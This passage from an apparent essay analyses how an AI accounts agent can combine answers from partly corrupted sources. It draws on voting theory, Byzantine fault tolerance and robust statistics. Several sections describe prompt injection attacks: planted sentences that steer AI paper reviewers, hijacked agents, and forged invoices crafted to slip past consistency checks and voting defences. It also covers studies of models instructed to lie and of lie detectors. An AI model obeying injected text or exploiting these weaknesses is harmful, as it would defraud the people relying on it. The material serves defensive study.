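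The strategy depends on choosing each question after hearing the previous answers. If the questioner has to submit all her questions in advance, each object has a fixed list of true answers. With enough objects, two of these lists will differ in no more than about half of the places. The liar gives the first object's answers in half of those places and the second object's in the rest, so whichever of the two is right, only about a quarter of the answers are false.

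A questioner can do better than this without waiting for each answer before choosing the next question. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang, 2022) studies the equivalent problem of sending a message over a line that an adversary can corrupt. It shows that for any fraction of corrupted bits below a third, a fixed number of rounds of feedback is enough however long the message is, although that number grows as the fraction approaches a third.

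The kind of question matters as well. If the questioner asks only about separate binary digits, the liar can use every lie on one digit, and no other answer will contradict them. A formula in Dhagat and colleagues' paper implies that if 10% of the answers may be false, no number of such questions can guarantee finding one object among more than 512. An agent's questions about an invoice are often like this. Answers about the supplier's name and the due date don't constrain the answer about the bank account.

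To learn a single yes-or-no fact in this game, the agent can only repeat the question. The majority answer is right if fewer than half of the answers are false.

### Advice that is partly wrong

The skier's untrusted advice was either right or chosen entirely by an adversary. *Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2023) covers the cases in between. It treats advice as the answers to k yes-or-no questions, at most H of which are false, and uses results on the Rényi-Ulam game to determine how much the advice helps.

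One of their examples is a seller who sees one price a day and must accept or reject it on the spot. Suppose that all prices are between €1 and €100. Without advice, the seller can hold out for €10, and so always gets at least a tenth of the best price. With advice, the seller uses the answers to choose a better minimum price. For ten answers, their formulas give the following ratios of the best price to the price the seller gets:

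| False answers allowed for (H) | Ratio their method guarantees | Lowest ratio any deterministic method could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.16 |

Allowing for one false answer weakens the seller's guarantee only slightly, but once four of the ten may be false, the method guarantees no more than the seller could get without advice. The seller must choose H in advance. If more than H answers are false, the guarantee in the table no longer holds, although Angelopoulos and Kamali show how to add a separate safeguard.

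### When the text controls every answer

All these results need a limit on the lies, and nothing sets one for a model that has read an attacker's text. If the text can influence every answer, a forged invoice can make the model reply to each question exactly as it would for a genuine one. The agent receives the same answers in both cases, so no choice of questions can separate them. (A source that always lied would cause no difficulty, because the agent could reverse its answers. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know when to reverse them.)

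The share of lies can reach 100% in practice. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models as reviewers of 1,000 conference papers. GPT-5-mini rated 54% of the papers favourably. Adding two sentences to the papers that called the work really good and asked for high scores raised this to 100%, and a negative version lowered it to 0%. A few models hardly reacted, but they also often gave ratings the review form didn't allow, so they may have been bad at following instructions.

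Newer models can be much harder to manipulate, as GPT-5.4 was in the test of twelve AI reviewers described earlier. But when Li and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash in that test, the wording mattered most, and the strongest version almost fully controlled the result. Repeating the same instruction up to nine times in a paper made no consistent difference. An attacker therefore gains more by improving the wording than by repeating a weak instruction.

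Many attacks work only some of the time, which gives repetition a chance. Whether it helps depends on something that a single attack success rate doesn't reveal. Suppose that 30% of forged invoices get a yes when the accounts agent asks once. Every forgery might have a 30% chance on each try, or 30% of forgeries might succeed every time and the rest never. If 1% of invoices are forged and the model's errors on genuine invoices are independent, the company's average gain per invoice is:

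| The agent pays if | Every forgery has a 30% chance on each try | 30% of forgeries always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is yes | −€3.89 | −€3.89 |
| At least three of five answers are yes | +€5.05 | −€3.17 |
| All five answers are yes | +€11.35 | −€6.51 |

Requiring five yes answers is the best of these rules in one case. It is the worst in the other, where the same forgeries succeed every time, because it stops none of them and sends more genuine invoices to staff.

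Some real attacks seem to work only sometimes, while others fail every time. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. On average, 57% of attacks worked on a single attempt and 80% worked at least once in 25 attempts. Repetition therefore helps an attacker who can keep sending the same text. The agent ran on a model from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

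An attacker who can test texts beforehand, as in the attack that reworded abstracts, will choose the ones that work every time. This brings the company's situation closer to the one in the right-hand column.

*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested majority voting against injected instructions. On six kinds of task, a small Llama model with no defence did what the attacker wanted in 54% to 87% of cases. Taking the most common of several answers reduced this to between 34% and 45%, but the model still performed poorly on its original tasks.

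Liu and colleagues' defence brought attack success close to zero. It asks the model several times with different general instructions about how to reason. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it then discards any reply outside the set and takes the most common of the rest. In the experiments, the attacker usually wanted the model to do a different task, such as detecting spam when the question was about the topic of a news story. The filter removes "spam" because it isn't a news topic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the attacker's answer is also a permitted answer, as it is when a forger wants a yes to a yes-or-no question.

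Asking a different question may work better than repeating the same one. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies medical systems in which several models work on a case together. It finds that a model that has followed an injected claim usually rejects the claim when asked to judge it against the patient's observations. The paper tests a defence based on this against attackers who adjusted their text after seeing the system's answers, and their success rate fell from 54–84% to 27–35%. These attackers didn't know about the defence. The check also needs observations that the attacker didn't write, and an email from a forger contains none.

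### Cross-checking the answers

A cross-check uses questions whose answers must satisfy a known relation. The agent might ask the model whether an invoice is genuine and, separately, whether it is forged. If hidden text tells the model to answer yes to everything, the two answers contradict each other, so the agent can send the invoice to staff. If the text instead leads the model to classify a forged invoice as genuine, the model answers yes and then no, as it should for a genuine invoice, so the cross-check doesn't detect the error.

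Every consistency check has this limit. It rejects a set of answers only if they can't all be true together, and a forger can always avoid that by describing a situation in which the invoice is genuine. Asking for the net amount, the tax and the total will catch a forger who changed one figure and forgot the others, but it is easy to make up three figures that add up. Contradictions are useful in the Rényi–Ulam game only because the liar isn't allowed enough lies to make the whole story consistent.

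Cross-checks are more useful against attacks that take over the model completely. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent twice on the same outside data, once with the user's request and once with a neutral prompt in its place. If both runs lead to a similar action, such as sending money to the same account, the action probably came from the data rather than the user, so the system raises an alarm. Combined with an added warning in the prompt, this reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks. The system would probably miss a false verdict, because the verdict answers the agent's question and the neutral run doesn't contain that question. The paper also describes an older check that adds a question with a known answer and tests whether the model still gives that answer. A forger can pass this check by influencing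 only the verdict.

A questioner can also use follow-up questions to look for contradictions that nobody specified in advance. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) generates questions to reveal conflicts between a model's explanation and its other answers. These questions can expose a poorly constructed false explanation, but an adversary with access to a similar model can run the same questions first and correct the explanation before sending it.

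The most direct follow-up is to ask the model whether it lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, including one that reads a model's internal activity after it is asked such a question. On models instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better as the models became more capable. To test the detectors on less obvious lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed the opposite of what they said. They concluded that current detectors can't support high confidence about a model's beliefs. Even a perfect lie detector would miss many forged invoices, because a model misled by a forgery believes its wrong answer.

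## How many separate sources does it take to outvote the corrupted ones?

The accounts agent can also consult sources other than the quarantined model. The company's order records, the bank's register of account holders and a phone call to the supplier could each confirm an invoice, and a forger would have to corrupt several of them to win a vote. Computer scientists have studied such votes since the early 1980s. They call a failure a Byzantine fault if the component may behave in any way, including the most harmful one. Few sources are needed if the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of them.

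### Generals with a traitor among them

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army camped around a city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends the others, called lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

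Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. For the same reason, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander says "retreat", whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore send one of them to attack and the other to retreat.

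The same argument covers larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor would then control only two parts, so the method for six would also work for three, which is impossible. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

Four generals can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to each of three lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Each lieutenant now has three versions and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true versions and so follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

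The problem is hard largely because a traitor can misquote the others. Lamport and colleagues show that if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal ones can agree no matter how many traitors there are. A lieutenant who sees two conflicting orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is a traitor. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so a signed payment order is still harmful if someone deceived the person who signed it.

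### When one trusted agent counts the votes

The accounts agent has an easier task than the generals because it hears every source directly and decides alone. Suppose at most f sources are corrupted and all the others answer correctly. If f + 1 sources say that an invoice is genuine, at least one of them is honest, so the invoice is genuine. If there are 2f + 1 sources in total, at least f + 1 are honest, so the majority is right. With at most one corrupted source, two approvals are therefore enough to accept an invoice, and three sources are enough to rely on a majority vote.

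The right number also depends on what a false refusal costs. If the agent pays when at least k of n sources say yes, a forger must corrupt k sources to get paid, while someone who wants to block a genuine invoice must corrupt n − k + 1. With two sources and a yes required from both, one corrupted source can't release a payment, but it can send a genuine invoice to staff, which costs €15. If the agent adds a third source and still requires only two yeses, one corrupted source can't do either, but the third source is worth having only if false refusals are expensive or frequent.

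The agent needs more sources if it can't wait for every answer. All f corrupted sources may never reply, so it has to be ready to decide once n − f answers are in. But the missing answers may belong to honest sources that are slow, so f of the answers it has may be false. For the correct answers to form a majority, n − f must be at least 2f + 1, so n must again be at least 3f + 1.

All these numbers depend on honest sources agreeing. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argue that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable for a battle plan, but an invoice is either genuine or forged, and approving a forged one is wrong even if the vote was close. An honest mistake affects the count as much as a corrupted answer does, so if e honest sources may be wrong, the agent needs 2(f + e) +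 1 sources.

The table shows how often a majority is wrong if each honest source errs independently 5% of the time and a corrupted source always gives the wrong answer.

| Number of sources | None corrupted | One corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

When one of three sources is corrupted, their vote is wrong almost twice as often as a single honest source, even though three is the textbook number for outvoting one corrupted source. The agent needs five sources, including the corrupted one, before the vote is more accurate than one honest source.

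The formulas also assume that the company knows f, the number of sources a forger can corrupt. It doesn't, but it can sometimes estimate what corrupting each source would cost. Suppose that altering the order records takes a €4,000 bribe and altering the bank's register takes another €4,000. Corrupting both would cost €8,000, more than the €6,000 a forger could gain, so requiring both to agree makes the fraud unprofitable. This calculation fails if one text can fool both sources, because corrupting the second then costs nothing extra.

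### Sources that fail together

Engineers usually justify a limit on the number of failures by arguing that the sources fail independently. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly accepts 5% of forgeries. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 0.7%. If all three accept the same forgeries, the vote still accepts 5%, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in the checkers' failures can make the majority wrong much more often. When several sources fail together for the same reason, it is called common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each checker's failures have a common cause and the rest are independent. The majority of three is then wrong about 1.1% of the time. A majority of eleven fully independent checkers would be wrong about six times in a million, but with the common cause it is wrong about 5,000 times in a million, because adding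 checkers doesn't reduce the 0.5% of forgeries that fool all of them.

Designers of AI systems still rely on errors being independent. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that a majority vote among five agents, each wrong on 5% of steps, is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. They justify treating the errors as independent mainly by giving each call a different random seed, and they treat errors as accidents rather than attacks. They also assume that agents seldom give the same wrong answer, with an upper limit on how often this happens that depends on the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question the limit is 100%, since there is only one wrong answer.

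Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

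But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The other nineteen could have outvoted them, but a real system would more likely have three versions. On either of those tests, 588 of the 2,925 possible trios, or about one in five, would have had at least two failing members.

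The students worked separately, but programs from both universities shared faults because the students had found the same things difficult. Several had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

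Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one application and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. More generally, independence is hard to confirm even where it exists. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

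The million tests were also random, which makes voting look more reliable than it would be against an attacker. An attacker with copies of three versions would search for inputs on which two of them fail, and would need only one.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

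Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. Replacing checkers with more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the checkers have in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranks highest. With real models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent.

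In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated attempts in the previous section, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%) and far less often than expected from independent judges of the same quality (about 94%). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

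The test's design explains part of this, since Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree and took the majority of 100 human opinions as the truth. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. The nine judges were again worth about two votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two answers.

Two other tests had similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-member juries drawn from its five best small models and reports that the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong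 option 87% of the time.

These tests measure honest errors. A panel whose members judge honest material differently can still fail together under attack, as the four models did in Tomazini and colleagues' study of medical manuscripts. To find out whether a panel would resist a forger, the company would have to measure how often one forged text fools several panel members.

### Honest reports of a manipulated input

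Honest sources can all be wrong together if they pass on the same false input. Lamport and colleagues discuss this in their section on building reliable computers. Several processors can outvote a broken one only if the working processors all start from the same data. A solution to the generals' problem ensures that they do, but if the data come from a broken radar, the processors will all agree on a false reading. A missile defence system therefore needs several radars as well as several computers.

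Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost more than $100 million in this way in October 2022. Its customers could borrow against their holdings, which the platform valued using prices from outside exchanges. A trader took a large position that would gain if the platform's own token, MNGO, rose in price, and then bought MNGO on those exchanges. Little MNGO was normally traded, so the purchases raised its price more than tenfold in less than an hour. The price feeds reported the increase correctly. The platform therefore assigned the trader's position a very high value, and the trader borrowed against it and withdrew the money.

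Adding more reporters would not have helped, because they would all have reported the same market price. No reporter was corrupted, so even a rule that tolerates no corrupted reporters would have accepted the price. A limit on borrowing against a thinly traded token would have reduced the loss. So would a price averaged over time, since a tenfold rise that lasts one hour raises a 24-hour average by less than 40%.

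The accounts agent's sources can share an input in less obvious ways. If staff call the supplier using the phone number on the invoice, the forger answers. If an employee updated the supplier's bank details last month after receiving a forged email, the order records and the invoice will agree, and both will be wrong. The company can look for such links by tracing each source's information back to someone the forger could not have influenced, and count two sources that lead back to the same email as one.

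### Splitting the input instead of copying it

An agent that has several documents can give each one to a separate model, so that each document influences only one vote, and then combine the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' invoice folder example separates documents in the same way, but each answer there triggers its own action.

The best-known example is RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It protects systems that search for documents and have a language model answer a question from them. These systems normally put all the documents into one prompt, so one poisoned document can control the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each document, then combines the answers to limit the influence of a few poisoned ones.

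This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Suppose the agent wants to know which of two phone numbers belongs to a supplier and finds ten web pages. Seven readers return number A, two return number B and one finds neither. If an attacker rewrites a page that supported A so that it supports B, A loses one vote and B gains one, so each rewritten page reduces A's lead of five by at most two. After two rewritten pages A still leads by at least one, but three could reverse the result. In general, an attacker who rewrites m pages cannot change the winner if its original lead is greater than 2m.

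The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker writes, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. It also lets an agent reason backwards from the votes it sees, as it must in practice. If one number leads by more than 2m votes, and an attacker wrote at most m of the pages, that number would have won without the attack. If the lead is 2m or less, the agent can hold the payment and ask a person.

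Free text is harder, because two honest answers may express the same fact in different words. One of RobustRAG's methods counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold and has the model write a final answer from the rest. If the threshold is higher than the number of poisoned pages, a word that appears only in those pages cannot reach the final step.

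To certify a test question, the researchers start with the keywords in the honest answers. Some appear often enough to pass the threshold whatever the attacker does. Others fall just short, so the attacker can choose whether they pass. The researchers try every combination of keywords the attacker could produce and certify the question only if the model answers correctly each time. This requires knowing the right answer, so the certificate measures the method's strength on a set of test questions. It doesn't establish that the honest pages used by a working system are correct.

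ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 method, looks for a large group of documents that don't contradict each other and favours those that a search engine ranks highly, treating rank as a sign of trustworthiness. Simple voting is weak on the open web because an attacker who can publish one page can often publish twenty. Ranking helps against this only if getting pages to the top of the results is harder than publishing them.

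The readers in such a system can all be copies of one model. If ten copies each read a different page, a poisoned page can corrupt only one vote, but if ten different models all read the same poisoned page, it can corrupt all ten. A company that can afford only one protection against injected text should therefore give each reader a different page rather than buy more models. The copies may still misread unpoisoned pages in the same way.

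Splitting documents among separate readers makes it harder to answer questions that depend on combining them. If one page names a supplier's parent company and another gives the parent's bank, neither reader alone can tell which bank the supplier's parent uses. Splitting also can't help with a single forged invoice, because the forger wrote every page. The agent would have to compare the invoice with documents from elsewhere, such as the original order and the warehouse's delivery note, and have a separate reader extract the relevant facts from each.

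### Byzantine voting among language models

Several research groups have applied the generals' problem to language models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that discuss a problem without a trusted leader. In each round, an agent scores the answers it receives from the others. It discards the worst of those it rates below its own, up to a limit F that must be chosen in advance, and then reconsiders its answer using the rest.

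An earlier method gives more weight to agents that report greater confidence. In one test of both methods on competition mathematics, four honest agents ran GPT-5.6-sol and three adversarial agents sent wrong answers with a claimed confidence of 100%. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems with the new method and 10.0% with the earlier one. An attacker can always claim to be certain, so agents should never let a source set the weight of its own vote.

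In the same test, each of the four honest agents had solved every problem before any discussion. A trusted agent that only counted the seven initial answers would therefore have found a correct majority of four to three every time, so the discussion made the result slightly worse. Discussion did help weaker models in other tests. On a set of 500 mathematics problems with one adversary among seven agents, the accuracy of the two weak honest agents rose from about 43% to between 55% and 60%.

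The adversaries in these tests only repeated a weak model's answers and overstated their confidence. They controlled some of the agents but not the question. Each honest agent could check an answer by working through the mathematics itself, whereas an agent judging a forged invoice has only the forger's text and may rate the wrong answer highest.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) separates the agents that write answers from those that score them. It combines the scores with a kind of median and assumes that most agents in each group are honest.

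Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, doubt how much of the classical theory carries over to language models. Classical protocols require honest participants to produce byte-for-byte identical values, but language models given the same evidence write different sentences. In their measurements, honest explanations differed from each other by more than an attacker needed to change them, so a filter that removed unusual explanations would remove honest ones too. A stricter output format reduced the differences between honest agents about twentyfold. Besides keeping out injected commands, this is another reason to have models choose from a fixed list.

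A fixed list doesn't make honest agents agree, though. Xu and Ounis found an attack on their own protocol in a case where eight honest agents judged a scientific claim. Five considered the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Two adversarial agents voted with the three, which tied the vote at five each. The published rules broke ties in favour of "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. Two corrupted agents among ten is well within the classical limit, but the honest majority led by only two votes. Xu and Ounis fixed the flaw by requiring a lead of at least one vote, but three adversarial agents would still have won six to five.

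If the sources are agents that talk to each other, the number of corrupted ones may grow during the discussion. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised. An agent can avoid this by collecting answers separately and never passing them between sources.

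*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) objects that the independence behind the classical limit is unsafe to assume for language models, because models with similar training can fail in the same way. The 3f + 1 theorem itself assumes only that there are at most f failures, whatever their cause, and doesn't require them to be independent. But without independence or some other argument, a designer has no reason to believe that f is small, so the objection applies to almost every practical use of the theorem.

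Their system reviews changes that AI agents propose to cloud computers, such as deleting files or opening a database to the internet. It chooses between two and seven reviewers depending on the risk, from different model families and with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Some reviewers can veto a change. He and Yu tested it on invented scenarios, and measured how often each arrangement approved an unsafe change or rejected a safe one:

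| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Several reviewers using different models, with roles and vetoes | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model gave no better protection than a single agent, though the comparison is imperfect because the two arrangements may have used different models. The improvement in the last row depends heavily on the reviewers' specialised roles as well as on the choice of models. With different models but the same general instructions for every reviewer, the system approved 14.8% of unsafe changes.

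He and Yu then simulated increasingly correlated failures among the reviewers. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4% when failures were completely correlated. An attacker would try to make the reviewers fail together. The unsafe scenarios were dangerous changes, such as deleting the only usable backup, rather than texts written to deceive the reviewers. All the reviewers receive the same proposal and record of evidence, so a hostile passage in either would reach all of them.

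## How should scores and estimates from partly corrupted sources be combined?

Counting votes works for yes-or-no answers, but many oracles return a number, such as a rating, a price or a probability. Whoever corrupts one of these oracles can choose how far its number is from the truth.

Suppose the company buys only from suppliers that score at least 6.5 out of 10, and nine sources rate one supplier. Seven honest sources give it 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. A competitor controls the other two, and both give it 0. The company could combine the ratings using the mean, the median (the middle rating when sorted) or a trimmed mean, which here drops the two highest and two lowest ratings and averages the other five.

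| Method | Honest ratings only | With two 0s | With two 10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The two zeros lower the mean to 5.4, so a company that relied on it would reject a good supplier. The trimmed mean falls slightly, because trimming removes two 8s from honest sources along with the zeros, but it stays above 6.5.

Deleting suspicious ratings and averaging the rest can fail because several outliers can mask each other, as Po-Ling Loh warns in the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025). These nine ratings are an example. A common rule deletes anything more than two standard deviations from the mean. It would have deleted a single 0, but two zeros lower the mean and raise the standard deviation so much that the cut-off falls below 0, and both stay. The competitor could also have given two 5s, which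 look honest. They would have affected the median and the trimmed mean exactly as much as the zeros did, since both methods use only the fact that these ratings are the lowest.

### The breakdown point

A method's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and Donoho and Huber later gave it a simple form for finite samples, as Davies and Gather recount in *The Breakdown Point*. *Breakdown and Groups* defines this form as k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n inputs that must be changed to make the error arbitrarily large.

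If the nine sources could name any number, one corrupted source could break the mean, three could break the trimmed mean, and five could break the median. With up to four corrupted sources, the median stays within the range of the honest answers. As the number of sources grows, the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero and the median's approaches one half. According to Loh's notes, one half is the highest limit possible for any method where adding a constant to every answer adds the same constant to the result.

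The breakdown point is only a rough guide to safety. No result can move arbitrarily far on a scale from 0 to 10, and a method can give a harmful answer well before it breaks down. Suppose the competitor controlled four of the nine sources and the honest five gave 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. If the competitor's four sources all gave 0, the median would fall from 7 to 6, and the company would reject the supplier.

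Robust methods also waste some of the information in honest reports. When reports are uncorrupted and normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more sources than the mean for the same precision. Peter Huber's compromise treats reports near the centre as the mean does, but caps the influence of distant ones.

### An error that more sources cannot remove

In 1964 Huber proposed the model of contamination that statisticians still use. Each report comes from the honest distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution H with probability ε:

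F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH.

Nothing limits H, so an adversary may choose it. (This is the mixture behind the set of probabilities that the company used earlier to decide whether to pay.)

Suppose that honest reports are normally distributed around the truth and that 10% of all reports are corrupted. The attacker does most damage to the median by putting every corrupted report on the same side, say far above the truth. Of 1,000 reports, 900 are then honest and 100 are very high. The median has 500 reports below it, and all of them are honest, so it lies at the point that exceeds 500/900, or 55.6%, of the honest reports. On a normal curve, that point is 0.14 standard deviations above the centre. In general, the shift b satisfies

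(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2,

where Φ(b) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than b standard deviations above its centre.

| Corrupted share ε | Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

The attack shifts the median by 0.14 however many reports there are. With 100 reports, the median's random error is typically about 0.14 too, so the shift is hard to tell from random error. With 10,000 reports, the random error falls to about 0.014. An agent that judged its precision from the number of reports would then be very confident of a wrong answer. As Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) point out in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, random error shrinks as the data set grows, but the error from wholly corrupted data does not.

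A more sophisticated method than the median wouldn't help. Suppose the truth is one of two values that lie 0.28 standard deviations apart. If the honest bell curve for each value is scaled to 90% of its height, the outline formed by the higher curve at each point has an area of 1, so it is a possible distribution of reports. Each scaled curve fits under this outline and leaves 10% of the area for the attacker to supply. The agent could therefore see the same reports in both cases and would have to give the same answer, which must be at least 0.14 standard deviations from one of the two values. Loh's notes use this construction to prove that the median's largest shift is the smallest possible. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) finds that the median remains the best method, up to a constant factor, even as the corrupted share approaches one half.

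Huber's attacker can only add reports. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes a stronger attacker, now standard in research on algorithms, who sees the honest reports and then replaces some of them. Someone who posts false reviews is Huber's kind of attacker, while someone with access to the review site's database is the stronger kind. If the competitor adds two zeros to the seven honest ratings, the median stays at 7, but if the competitor replaces the two 8s with zeros, the median falls to 6. In a large sample, replacing the lowest 10% of reports with very high ones shifts the median by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for Huber's attacker.

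Estimating many quantities at once is harder than estimating one. If each source rates a supplier on 100 features and the agent takes the median rating for each feature, each median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations. The combined error can then be 1.4 standard deviations in straight-line distance, and it grows with the number of features. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024), every method known before 2016 either had this weakness or became impossibly slow as the number of features rose. Two research groups then found fast methods that largely avoid it. If corrupted reports move the average a long way in some direction, they must also spread the data out in that direction. An algorithm can therefore look for the direction with too much spread and remove the reports responsible, but it has to know roughly how much honest reports vary.

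### When honest experts may share their mistakes

The calculation for the normal curve assumes that honest reports are independent, which is doubtful given the evidence on language models. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, n experts each answer yes or no to the same question. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. The other k experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and coordinate their answers. The agent sees only the number of yes answers and must give a forecast between 0 and 1.

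Guo and Kong look for the forecast with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the agent's expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the experts' mistakes are related. They use regret because worst-case loss wouldn't separate good methods from bad ones, since every method does badly if the honest experts know nothing.

If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no) and k experts are corrupted, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. For example, suppose two of ten experts are corrupted and seven of the ten say an invoice is genuine. Dropping two yes and two no answers leaves five yes and one no, so the forecast is 5/6, or 83%.

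The proof starts from the worst case, in which either eight or two of the eight honest experts say yes when the invoice is genuine, and either six or none do when it is forged. The two corrupted experts say no to genuine invoices and yes to forged ones, so the agent sees either eight yes answers or two whether the invoice is genuine or forged. The ideal forecaster, however, can tell all four cases apart and never errs. The agent's best response is to forecast 1 after eight yes answers and 0 after two, as the trimmed mean does.

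We still need to show that no other case is worse for the trimmed mean. Between two and eight yes answers, each additional yes raises its forecast by the same amount, so only the average number of yes answers matters. The honest experts' accuracy determines their contribution to that average, and the corrupted experts can change the average by at most two.

The resulting regret is

e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ),

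where e is the error rate of one honest expert and γ = k/n is the corrupted share. The total number of experts doesn't matter. If honest experts are right 80% of the time and both answers are equally likely to be true:

| Corrupted share of experts | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.225 |
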